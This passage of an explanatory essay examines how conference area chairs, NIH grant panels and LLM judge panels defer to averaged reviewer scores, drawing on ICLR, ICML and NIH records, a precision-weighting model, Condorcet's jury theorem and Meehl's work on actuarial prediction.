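# Persuading Judges Who Defer to Averaged Scores

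## How conferences, grant panels, courts and AI judges use other people's ratings

In many institutions, some people study a case closely and someone else decides it. At a conference, several researchers read and score each submitted paper, and another researcher, who handles many papers, recommends which ones to accept. Scientists score grant applications, and the director of a funding institute chooses among them. The person making the final recommendation or choice rarely has time to repeat the reading, so it is tempting to rely on the average score, which is already available.

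Anyone who wants a particular outcome can exploit the temptation to defer to an average score. Besides defending the paper itself, someone with a doubtful paper can argue that the one hostile reviewer misread it, quote the friendlier reviewers, or persuade somebody to raise a score before the average reaches the decision-maker. No study found so far has tested all of these tactics on the same decision-makers, so any ranking of them has to draw on separate experiments and records.

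The same few roles recur in every setting. The *judge* is the person, panel or model that makes the final decision after others have rated the case. A *rater* is anyone whose score or vote the judge receives. A *persuader* is a party that wants a particular decision and can address the judge or the raters, such as an author, a grant applicant, a litigant or an AI system arguing for an answer. One person can fill two roles. For example, a reviewer who presses the judge to reject a paper is both a rater and a persuader. An *aggregate* is a single number calculated from several ratings, such as a mean, a median or a vote count.

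### Conference review in machine learning

Conference papers carry more weight in computer science than in most fields, and the leading machine-learning conferences review them much as journals do, but faster and all at once. The best-documented case is ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, because it publishes its reviews and decisions even for papers it rejects. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes its review process.

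Three to five reviewers, most often four, read each paper. For its 2026 conference, ICLR assigned three reviewers automatically, had the *area chair* (who reads a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection) find a fourth, and aimed for at least three good reviews per paper. Each reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and asks the authors questions. Reviewers also score the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, their own confidence, and the paper overall. The overall rating is the score people pay most attention to.

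In 2024 and 2025, ICLR reviewers had to give an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, with 10 the best. The steps on that scale are uneven, so moving up one step can change the average by different amounts. With four reviewers, the mean rises by a quarter of a point if one of them moves from 5 to 6, and by half a point if one moves from 3 to 5. For 2026, ICLR switched to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which makes the steps even but makes means from different years hard to compare.

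Once the reviews are out, the authors may post a *rebuttal*, their written reply to the reviewers. At ICLR they may also revise the paper. Reviewers then discuss the paper with the authors and with one another. ICLR asks reviewers to stay open to raising or lowering their rating, to update the review at the end, and to explain what did or did not change their minds. Other conferences limit the exchange more. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) allowed a rebuttal, one follow-up from the reviewer and one from the authors, each of at most 5,000 characters.

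The area chair then writes a *meta-review*, which summarises the reviews and discussion and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Senior area chairs and programme chairs can still intervene, but for most purposes the area chair is the judge. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, wrote in *Refining the Review Cycle* that an area chair's judgment about how to combine the reviews "largely determines our program".

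ICLR gives area chairs mixed advice about how much of that judgment should be their own. Its *Area Chair Guidelines* for the 2025 conference describe the chair's assessment as a critical factor in the whole process, but let chairs choose whether to include their own views in the meta-review, which can be as short as 60 words. ICLR also declined to show area chairs how ratings were distributed across the conference, and told them to go by the reviews and the quality of the papers.

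Scores still influence decisions indirectly, however. A paper is *borderline* if its aggregate score is so close to the threshold that one changed rating can alter the decision. ICLR identifies these papers mainly by their scores and the spread between them, and for 2025 it required area chairs to meet online with the reviewers of each one, typically three or four papers per chair. Area chairs also have more work when they disagree with the reviewers. For 2026, ICLR told senior area chairs to be ready to discuss every case in which an area chair's recommendation went against the reviewers'. Area chairs can expect to avoid that discussion when they agree with the reviewers on a clear-cut paper.

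### Why time is short

By ICLR's count, ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, a little over four each, in about three weeks. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Hiemstra (2026) put ICLR 2027 submissions at 60,000, roughly three times the previous year's, but that figure comes from a social-media post, not from the organisers.

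An area chair's workload is easy to underestimate. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, a volunteer chair, leimao, describes receiving 16 papers, more than in any earlier year, and having to fit the work into working days and weekends. At four reviews a paper, that is 64 reviews to read, plus the rebuttals and follow-ups, not counting the papers themselves.

Some of what a chair might want to check takes a long time. The organisers of ICLR 2027 divide a paper's merit into significance, which they regard as a matter of taste, and correctness, which they regard as mostly objective. But they add that correctness "can require a huge amount of work to verify", and there may not be enough qualified people to do it in a field with many more newcomers than experts.

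### Who can reach the area chair, and when

Access to the judge at ICLR 2027 depends on the conference calendar. ICLR scheduled the release of reviews for October 29, 2026, and a public discussion until November 11. During those two weeks, authors and reviewers could reply to each other, and anyone else with an account could comment under their own name. A commenter can restrict a message to area chairs and those above them, and authors can write to their area chair directly, so a persuader can address the judge without the raters seeing it. ICLR expects area chairs to respond promptly to reasonable inquiries.

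From November 12 to December 2, reviewers and area chairs discussed the papers privately, with decisions due on December 9. Authors therefore had to make their case before November 12, to the reviewers and the area chair together. A reviewer who strongly wanted a paper accepted or rejected had about three more weeks to persuade the area chair.

In a 2026 NeurIPS pilot, some area chairs wrote a first meta-review before authors replied, to give them context for their rebuttals. This lets authors know what the area chair thinks of the reviews while they can still respond.

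### Grant panels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, uses a more mechanical rule. Its scale is also reversed, with 1 as the best score and 9 as the worst.

NIH sends each application to a panel of scientists and assigns at least three of them to read it closely, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Grant panels usually assign two or three, according to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020). The assigned reviewers write critiques and enter preliminary scores, and the average of those scores largely determines whether the panel discusses the application. Panels ordinarily discuss the better-scoring half. With more than 35,000 applications waiting for the January 2027 round,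 NIH has cut that share to between 30 and 35 per cent in most meetings, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Applications in the middle third are not discussed but can still win funding.

What happens at the meeting is set out in NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases. The assigned reviewers present their views and may revise their scores in light of the discussion. They enter their official scores where the rest of the panel can see them. Then every other member, including those who never read the application closely, privately marks a whole number from 1 to 9. NIH takes the mean of all these scores, rounds it to one decimal place and multiplies by 10:

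overall impact score = 10 × (mean of all members' scores, rounded to one decimal)

A mean of 1.34 is rounded to 1.3, then multiplied by 10 to give 13. The best possible result is 10 and the worst is 90. Members with a conflict of interest do not vote.

A reviewer on a large panel can change the final score more by persuading other members than through their own rating, as an invented panel of 25 shows. Suppose the three assigned reviewers give 2, 3 and 6, and the other 22 members all give 3. The mean is 3.08 and the final score is 31. If the reviewer who gave the 6 had given a 3, the final score would have been 30. If that reviewer instead keeps the 6 and persuades the other 22 to give 4, the mean rises to 3.96 and the final score to 40. A dissenter's own rating makes up one twenty-fifth of the mean on this panel, compared with a quarter on a conference paper with four reviewers.

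*How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (Eblen, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) explains that after the panel's review, an advisory council reviews the applications again, NIH staff give their advice, and the institute's director makes the funding decision. So the director is the judge and the panel members are raters. Members without an assigned reading fall between these roles, since they look at other people's scores before settling on their own.

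Grant applicants have much less access to reviewers than conference authors do. The procedure in NIAID's guide includes no rebuttal. Institute staff may sit in on the review meeting but take no part in it. Afterwards, panel members can edit their critiques but not their final overall scores. NIAID advises applicants to wait until they have the critiques before asking the programme officer about their chances of funding and perhaps about a revised application.

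NIH may soon withhold aggregate scores from applicants, staff, council members and institute leaders. In August 2026 it proposed to keep computing each application's final score but release only a category: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed" for the rest. One reason it gave was that scores are estimates with limited power to tell applications apart. Public comment closed on October 13.

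### Courts and AI judges

Appellate judges, who review the decisions of lower courts, defer to those courts on some questions. They also count how many earlier courts decided the same point each way, but they do not average ratings.

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that scores pieces of work or chooses between them. Despite the name, it is often only a rater, and a person or another program acts on its score. In a *judge panel*, several models rate the same item and someone combines their verdicts by vote or average, just as NIH combines its reviewers' scores. Whoever runs the system decides what each model reads. Each model always reads the work itself, which gives the author at least one way to address the judge. It may also read other raters' scores.

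Models are also entering the human settings. ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* allows reviewers and area chairs limited help from AI tools if they disclose it and submit the assessment they first wrote themselves.

One of the two quite different meanings of "debate" in this field is *judge-mediated debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model. The method is meant for oversight, because a judge who could not work out the answer alone may still be able to tell which argument withstands an able opponent's attack. The judge hears only from the debaters unless the organiser also supplies outside ratings or a vote count.

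Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and finally vote. *Multi-agent discussion* is a better name, because nobody outside the group weighs the arguments and the vote decides the outcome. A persuader therefore has to win votes, whereas in a judge-mediated debate the persuader has to convince a single judge, and a vote count matters only if that judge sees it and gives it weight.

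### One paper with ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8

Suppose four reviewers at a conference using the 2024 and 2025 ICLR scale give a paper 3, 6, 6 and 8. The mean is 5.75, and a paper usually needs about 6 to be accepted. The reviewer who gave it a 3 says the main proof has a gap, and the other three do not mention one.

An average rating of 6 is a rule of thumb for acceptance. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, accepted papers at ICLR 2025 averaged 6.43, and those accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance, averaged 6.23. These averages are not cut-offs, and at least one paper was accepted with a mean of 3.70. Still, an area chair with a dozen other papers to decide on will see 5.75 as just short of 6.

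The four ratings total 23, one point short of the 24 needed for a mean of 6. The scale has gaps, so if any one reviewer went up a single step, from 3 to 5, from 6 to 8 or from 8 to 10, the total would rise by two and the mean would become 6.25. The choice of scale matters nearly as much. Under the 2026 rules, the critical reviewer could not have given a 3 and would have had to pick 2 or 4. With the other ratings unchanged, a 2 would put the mean at 5.5 and a 4 would put it at 6.

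This arithmetic does not show whether the proof is correct. If the gap is real and the authors cannot repair it, the main result may be unproved despite three favourable ratings. If the critical reviewer has misread a step, the 3 is a mistake and the paper probably deserves a higher average than 5.75. The area chair can work through the proof, question the reviewers about it in the private discussion, or bring in an additional reviewer, which ICLR's guidelines allow when another opinion would make the recommendation more secure. All of these take time, and the authors have good reason to offer the chair a quicker way to decide.

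## What deferring to an average means, and how often judges do it

The quickest way to decide the paper with ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8 is to go by its mean of 5.75. A judge *defers to the aggregate* by giving it more influence on the decision than the judge's own reading of the case. An area chair can read a paper carefully and still defer, if they would usually follow the average when it conflicted with their own reading. Deferring isn't necessarily a mistake, since four specialists may well know more about a paper than one busy chair.

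### A binding rule, a starting point or a tie-breaker

Some institutions make the average a *binding rule*. They rank applications by mean score and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Most research funders work this way, with occasional exceptions for national priorities, according to *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018). One panel member can then "sink" an application with a score bad enough to pull the mean below the funding line. A few funders guard against this by giving each member a wildcard, which lifts an application above the line whatever the others think of it. Under a binding rule, a persuader gains nothing by winning over the person who signs the decision, because only the ratings count.

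Until recently, much of NIH came close to this. About half of its institutes set a *payline*, a cut-off based on scores or percentiles (NIH, 2025). They funded most applications inside the payline and, in special cases, some outside it. NIH told its institutes to stop relying on paylines starting in January 2026, and has since said that paylines put too much emphasis on numerical scores.

A judge can also treat an average as a strong *starting point* and depart from it only for a good reason. An ICLR area chair does this when they look at the scores first and then search the reviews for anything that should change the verdict. The persuader can then try to influence the judge as well as the raters. Someone whose paper has bad scores has to give the chair a reason to depart from them, while someone with good scores wants the chair to find none.

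Finally, a judge may read the case first and use the average only as a *tie-breaker*. The judge's own reading settles most cases, so they defer to the average only when they are still undecided. The average then decides the outcome, so an author with a weak paper and friendly reviewers only needs to leave such a judge unsure whether the paper is good.

The same area chair may well do all of these in one afternoon, treating a mean of 3 as settling the decision, a mean of 7 as a presumption in favor of acceptance, and a mean of 5.75 as something to consult after reading the paper.

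### Why agreement is weak evidence of deference

An area chair's decisions can match the average scores even if the chair doesn't defer to them. If reviewers and area chairs can both recognise good work, a chair who never saw the scores would still accept most of the highly rated papers and reject most of the others. High agreement is therefore likely whether chairs follow the scores or ignore them.

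Deference is easiest to identify when the average score and the text of the reviews support different decisions. In the running example, the mean is almost high enough for acceptance, but one review describes a gap in the main proof. An area chair who confirms the gap but accepts the paper anyway because three reviewers liked it has deferred to the average. If the chair had found no gap, accepting the paper would be little evidence either way.

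A clean test of deference would give area chairs identical papers and written reviews, and vary only the average score they saw. But in the records from conferences and grant panels, better papers tend to have both warmer reviews and higher scores, so it is hard to tell whether the judge responded to the paper, the reviews or the scores. Reviewers also often revise their ratings during a discussion in which the area chair takes part. If the chair reaches an independent view and persuades the reviewers to share it, the decision will match the average even though the chair influenced the average rather than deferring to it.

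### How much weight an average deserves

A simple model shows why a judge with little time should lean on the average. Suppose the paper has some true merit on the rating scale, and that the ratings and the judge's own reading are all imperfect measurements of it. The judge combines them:

estimate = w × mean rating + (1 − w) × own reading

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and deference in the sense defined above means a w of more than one half. To make the estimate as accurate as possible, the judge should set w by relative *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of the error. If n independent ratings each have an error with standard deviation s, the variance of their mean is s²/n. If the judge's own reading has an error with standard deviation t, its variance is t². The best weight is then:

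w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

If four independent ratings each have a standard deviation of 1.5, the variance of their mean is 2.25 / 4, or about 0.56. A careful judge whose own reading has a standard error of 1 should give that mean a weight of 1 / 1.56, or 0.64, while a hurried judge with a standard error of 3 should give it 9 / 9.56, or 0.94.

| Error of the judge's own reading | Weight on the mean (w) | Effect of raising the mean by half a point | Effect of raising the judge's own reading by one point |
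|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0.64 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.47 | +0.06 |

With these numbers, even the careful judge should defer. An area chair who is as accurate as one reviewer should act as a fifth reviewer, with a fifth of the weight. To deserve as much weight as the four reviewers combined, the chair would need to have half the error of a single reviewer.

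Suppose the area chair in the running example looks at the disputed proof, thinks the gap is real, and privately scores the paper 3. The careful chair's estimate is 0.64 × 5.75 + 0.36 × 3, or about 4.8. The hurried chair's is about 5.6. If the authors then persuade one reviewer to raise their score by one step, the mean rises to 6.25. The careful chair's estimate rises only to 5.1, but the hurried chair's rises to just over 6, the usual level for acceptance, even though that chair still thinks the paper deserves a 3.

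To get the same benefit as from that half-point rise in the mean, authors who argued with the chair directly would have to raise the careful chair's private rating by about 0.9 points and the hurried chair's by 8, which is nearly the full length of the scale. A chair's lack of time therefore favours anyone who can move the mean.

This holds only if hurried judges know how unreliable their own reading is. A chair who skims a paper, reads one vivid letter from its authors and feels certain will give that impression far more weight than the formula does. The model only describes what judges should do, and real judges may give the average more or less weight than it deserves.

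It also treats the four ratings as independent. Reviewers who share a blind spot, or who have read one another's reviews, provide less information than four separate opinions, so w should be lower. The ratings 3, 6, 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of about 2.1, not 1.5. If that is the true size of the reviewers' errors, the careful chair's weight on the mean falls to 0.48, and deference is no longer justified for this paper. Four ratings are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but a wide split is still some reason for a chair to read more closely.

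Some of the variation between ratings may come from how reviewers weigh the components of a paper, rather than how good they think those components are. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied how ICLR 2026 reviewers turned their marks for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating. They estimated the overall rating that reviewers as a group would give for each set of marks, then compared it with the rating each reviewer gave. In a simplified version of the review process, removing those individual differences changed nearly 16% of decisions. So a judge who defers to the mean also defers to each reviewer's own view of how much novelty should matter relative to rigour.

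### Conference decisions at the extremes and in the middle

At machine-learning conferences, average scores predict decisions extremely well at the top and bottom of the scale and much less well in between.

John Langford, who ran the programme of ICML 2012 with Joelle Pineau, was surprised at how uniform the decisions were. Reviewers chose between strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept, which Langford converted to numbers from 1 to 4. His blog post *ICML acceptance statistics* (2012) reports that no paper with an average below 2.2 was accepted and every paper above 3.1 was. Papers typically had three reviews, so only three averages were possible between those cutoffs. ICML accepted about 8% of papers at 2.33, 48% at 2.67 and 90% at 3.0.

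Moving one reviewer's score by one step is enough to get from each of those averages to the next. A paper with two weak rejects and a weak accept had about one chance in twelve of acceptance, and one with two weak accepts and a weak reject had about an even chance. The papers at 2.67 were probably better on the whole than those at 2.33, so the difference of 40 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of persuading one reviewer. The scores also date from after the discussion, by which time the typical spread between reviewers of the same paper had shrunk from 0.64 to 0.51. In a survey summarised in a separate post by Langford, *ICML survey and comments*, two-thirds of reviewers said that discussion had changed their mind about a paper. Some of the uniformity may therefore come from people settling their differences before anyone computed an average.

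Area chairs reported spending an average of 43 hours on the job, so haste doesn't obviously explain the ICML figures either. In the few cases Langford watched closely, he thought the area chairs were correcting errors in the reviews, though he found it hard to say how much.

ICLR's records show the same pattern on a larger scale. In 2019, according to *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), ICLR accepted all 43 papers with an average of at least 7.5 and rejected 204 of the 205 with an average of 4 or less. In data from the 2019 and 2021 conferences, a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average than a randomly chosen rejected one about 95.5% of the time. Easy comparisons contribute a lot to that high figure, since almost any competent chair would prefer most of the papers at 7.5 to most of those at 4, with or without seeing the scores.

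The middle of the scale is more informative. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) groups ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into narrow bands by mean score. The acceptance rate rose from 5.3% at about 4.0 to 15.4% at 4.5, 29.6% at 5.0, 48.0% at 5.5 and 73.5% at 6.0. The paper at 5.75 would fall between the last two bands. These rates somewhat understate how often area chairs accepted papers, because Xu and colleagues count papers withdrawn after review as not accepted. They also pool years with different rating scales, including 2026, when ICLR reset its scores partway through the process.

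Xu and colleagues found that a paper's topic helped to predict the decision even after they accounted for score and year. That would not have happened if chairs had been applying one cut-off to the mean, because acceptance would then have jumped from 0% to 100% at some point on the scale, whatever the topic. Among papers averaging about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates had 52.6% of their papers accepted, and the five with the lowest had 6.6%. Choosing the extremes from 55 topics exaggerates the difference. For 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points.

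Chairs were evidently using something besides the mean. Perhaps they knew that reviewers in some fields are harsher, or learned something from the reviews that the scores didn't reflect. They may also have favoured fashionable subjects. Xu and colleagues' data cannot separate these possibilities, because nobody has an independent measure of how good the papers were.

### When scores are close, do the words matter?

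In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, presented at the Peer Review Congress, Sun and Kejriwal compared how well scores and review text identify accepted papers. They used the 775 papers submitted to ICLR 2019 whose ratings were all between 4 and 7, of which ICLR accepted 246. One method selected the 246 papers with the highest mean scores. The other used a language model trained to recognise positive and negative reviews, and selected the 246 papers whose reviews it classed as most positive.

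Choosing the papers with the highest mean scores would have identified 203 of the 246 accepted papers. Choosing those with the most positive reviews would have identified 137, and choosing at random about 78. So even among papers with middling scores, the mean predicted the decision far better than the tone of the reviews did. But area chairs rejected 43 of the 246 papers with the best averages and accepted 43 with worse ones.

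This is the closest any of the conference records comes to comparing the influence of the average score with that of the review text, and it suggests that area chairs defer to the average. But tone is a crude summary of a review. A reviewer can describe a fatal error politely, or complain at length about trivial matters. Sun and Kejriwal also trained their model on reviews with scores below 4 or above 7, then applied it to reviews in between, where the signs of approval are presumably fainter. Area chairs who read the reviews closely could therefore have produced the same result.

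Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, examined ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2025 and found a larger role for tone. They call a paper borderline if its mean score is between 5 and 6, which is a wider category than papers whose decision would change if one rating changed. ICLR accepted 32.7% of these borderline papers. They used a language model to label each reviewer comment as positive, neutral or negative, and gave each paper the most common label among its reviewers. ICLR accepted 35.4% of papers with mainly positive reviews, 32.6% of those with mainly neutral reviews and 18.8% of those with mainly negative reviews.

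Negative reviews thus went with a much lower chance of acceptance, while positive reviews barely improved on neutral ones. This is encouraging for someone opposing a borderline paper, since hostile words may hurt its chances in ways the average does not reflect. But a paper at 5.0 probably has more negative reviews than one at 6.0, and both count as borderline, so the score may explain some of the difference between 18.8% and 32.6%.

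Reviewers' stated confidence made almost no difference in these borderline cases. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.58 for accepted papers and 3.61 for rejected ones. This gives little sign that area chairs weighted the most confident reviewers more heavily.

Jung and colleagues also found that among papers with a mean above 6, those with a wider spread of scores were less likely to be accepted, with a correlation of −0.14. The correlation was −0.11 among borderline papers and +0.09 among papers with a mean below 5, where more disagreement went with a slightly better chance of acceptance. Jung and colleagues suggest that one strong objection can override otherwise high scores, and that a few enthusiastic reviewers can sometimes save a paper with a low average.

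The pattern at the two ends fits the weighting model, since judges who trust the mean less when reviewers disagree will reject more papers with high means and accept more with low ones. But the pattern could also be partly arithmetic. A paper averaging 8 is almost certain to be accepted, and its ratings can't vary much on a scale that stops at 10, whereas a paper averaging 6.2 is less certain to be accepted and its ratings can vary more. The reported tests relate spread to acceptance within each group without holding the mean fixed, so they cannot rule this out. Sun and Kejriwal's finding that rejected papers had more varied scores than accepted ones, with an average standard deviation of 0.80 against 0.59, is open to the same doubt. Jung and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

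### What conference organisers say about overruling scores

NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers. In *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the programme chairs published a histogram of scores coloured by decision and wrote that acceptances were generally consistent with reviewers' opinions of the papers.

They also described exceptions in both directions. Many area chairs fought for papers that reviewers disliked, and the programme chairs often agreed. Other area chairs found serious problems that the reviewers had missed, sometimes after the authors had sent their rebuttal. The programme chairs asked senior area chairs to discuss whether the evidence was convincing, and NeurIPS then rejected papers with high ratings.

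These cases are better evidence of independent judgment than any correlation, because in each one somebody read the paper or its reviews and went against the scores. The programme chairs gave no count of them, however, so they don't show how often this happens. The chairs checked many of the outlying decisions by hand, though they didn't have time to check them all. As at ICLR, going against the reviewers drew extra scrutiny, so the average is a starting point for the whole conference, even where individual chairs would rather ignore it.

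### How far grant panels move from their first scores

In a grant panel, deference can begin before the case reaches the final decision-maker, because most members score applications they have not read closely.

*An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) measured how far NIH panels moved from the assigned reviewers' first scores. It covered 1,395 standard research grant applications that 61 panels reviewed for the January 2009 round, when NIH scored applications from 1.0 (best) to 5.0. It left out applications that panels did not discuss or that scored worse than 3.0.

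The assigned reviewers' average score before the meeting had a correlation of 0.78 with the whole panel's average afterwards. The final score fell within the range of the assigned reviewers' preliminary scores in 80.2% of cases, was worse than all of them in 12.5%, and was better than all of them in 7.3%.

Panel members look rather deferential on these figures, but NIH's procedure explains some of the result. The assigned reviewers announced their scores before and after the discussion. Other members could score up to half a point outside the announced range without comment, but had to make a statement to the panel if they went further. The assigned reviewers' own votes also counted towards both averages. Members who heard a good summary of an application might also have reached similar scores on their own.

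Scores changed much more near the likely funding line. Of the applications with a preliminary average between 1.00 and 1.45, 85% stayed in that band. Of those between 1.46 and 1.60, only 37% stayed in theirs, while 34% improved and 29% got worse. So a persuasive panel member had the most to gain near the funding line, where the stakes were highest. Some movement is inevitable, though, when an average of twenty or more scores replaces an average of three.

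Martin and colleagues concluded that discussion had an important practical effect on over 13% of applications, meaning those whose scores moved by at least 0.15 and finished at 1.75 or better. Some of these applications may not have crossed a funding line, since a score can move by 0.15 and stay on the same side.

Gallo and colleagues separately report that discussion moved only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line. That range comes from two studies of other funders, one of medical research grants in Finland and one of panels run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and its resemblance to the NIH figure is a coincidence.

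Many proposals are so strong or so weak that no discussion would change their fate, so the share that crosses the funding line must be higher than ten per cent among proposals close to it. But before-and-after comparisons cannot show that discussion caused the change. Some proposals would have crossed if the same people had scored them again, or if more people had scored them without talking. To isolate the effect of discussion, a funder would need to have comparable panels score the same proposals without discussing them.

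Panel members' own accounts are mixed. In the survey by Gallo and colleagues, 71% of 671 reviewers thought discussion was very or extremely effective in influencing the outcome, but some of those who wrote comments were less impressed. One believed that "people just decide which of the assigned reviewers they like more" and vote accordingly. Another complained that if an application's average put it outside the range for discussion, the panel usually let it go to avoid a longer meeting. People who commented on the outcome tended to be more critical than those who did not, so these remarks cannot show how common such behaviour is. They do suggest that panel members sometimes defer to the average, by letting an application go, and sometimes to a favourite reviewer, by voting with them. In the second case, a persuader who can win over that reviewer need not worry so much about the others.

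### Taking the average away from the judge

NIH has proposed to stop showing final scores to staff, advisory councils and institute leaders, so these judges would see almost no aggregate scores. They would still receive the written critiques, a summary of the discussion and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria, according to *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes* (Cobb, 2026). In principle, the change would encourage them to read the reviews.

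The Society for Neuroscience (2026) agrees that scores should not settle funding decisions alone, but objects that the people choosing awards would no longer know which applications in the "most competitive" quarter the panel had ranked highest. The society expects that administrative priorities would guide their choices instead, and fears that outsiders would find it harder to notice when a decision departed from the panel's view. This objection challenges the weighting model's assumption that any weight taken from the mean goes to the judge's own assessment of merit. An institute director who has not read the applications has no such assessment and may decide on other grounds.

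## When following the average is the better choice

A judge who can't see the average, or chooses to ignore it, usually relies on their own hurried reading, influenced by any prejudices they have. Deferring to the average looks much better compared with that than with the decision of an ideal judge.

The simplest argument for following the average is that errors cancel. If one reviewer is too generous and another too harsh, the mean of their scores will tend to be closer to the truth than either score. As long as the errors are independent, each further rating makes the mean more precise.

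Deference also limits the damage a biased judge can do. Suppose an area chair dislikes a topic and privately marks its papers down by two points. In the weighting model, this lowers the weighted score by only 0.12 points if the chair gives the mean a weight of 0.94, but by 0.72 points if the weight is 0.64. Deference likewise protects the decision from a chair who is overly swayed by an eloquent letter from the authors.

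### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, stated the argument from numbers precisely in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, his theorem covers a group choosing between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by majority vote. It assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, each voter has the same probability of being right, which is more than one half. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

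Three voters reach the right verdict if all of them are right or exactly two are:

probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. But if each is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three voters and 27% with nine, so a group whose members are more often wrong than right would do better to let one of them decide.

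In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable holds up. They also see a basic tension between competence and independence. Such a tension could arise among reviewers who trained on the same textbooks. Their shared training may help make them all good judges of a proof, but it may also lead them all to overlook the same kind of mistake.

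### Why fixed rules often beat experts

The best evidence for limiting a judge's discretion comes from outside peer review. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether professionals or statistical formulas made better predictions about people from the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence and proposes an explanation.

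One of Meehl's examples was a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess gave each prisoner a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job, and added up the points. Of the men this method classified as safe to release, 86% kept to their parole, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of those it classified as likely to violate parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. So the sum did at least as well as either psychiatrist, and it classified every prisoner, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

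Later comparisons mostly had similar results. Recht cites a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were more accurate than experts by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them and roughly level in 48%. The experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues that covered 48 predictions, statistical methods were more accurate in 52%, experts were more accurate in 10%, and the rest were close.

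Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. Take 100 prisoners with identical records, of whom 70 will reoffend. A rule that predicts "will reoffend" for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who has only those records and predicts it for 80 of them will be right about 62 times (56 of the 80 and 6 of the other 20). If the future resembles the past and only the average success rate counts, nobody can beat the rule without more information.

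Experts sometimes do have more information. In Meehl's best-known example, an actuarial table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. An expert who notices should ignore the table. Meehl accepted this, but insisted on counting how often experts were right when they made such exceptions.

This evidence supports conference averages only in part. Meehl's comparisons required a short list of possible outcomes, the same data for both sides, and an outcome that somebody could later observe. An area chair can read the whole paper, while the mean is calculated from only four scores. No one has fitted the mean to a record of which papers turned out to be right, as a statistician would fit a parole formula. The warning about exceptions still applies, because a chair who overrules scores on a general impression of quality is probably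 adding another opinion about the same paper rather than a decisive fact like the broken leg.

### How many independent ratings does a judge really have?

Condorcet's theorem and the cancelling of errors both depend on independence. Suppose n ratings have errors with the same variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. To get the variance of the mean, add the n variances to the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs², and divide by n²:

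variance of the mean = (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The mean of m independent ratings would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of ratings*, which is how many independent ratings would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of ratings falls from the full count when the correlation between them, ρ, is 0 to just one when ρ is 1. Nine ratings with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 1.99, independent ratings. More raters of the same kind would barely help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, here about 2.3.

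That correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which Kohli gave the same questions to nine AI models from seven families. On MNLI and SNLI, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On AlphaNLI they chose the better of two explanations, and on RewardBench the better of two answers. For MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, the right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

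| Task | Average error correlation | Effective number of votes | Accuracy of the nine-model vote | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
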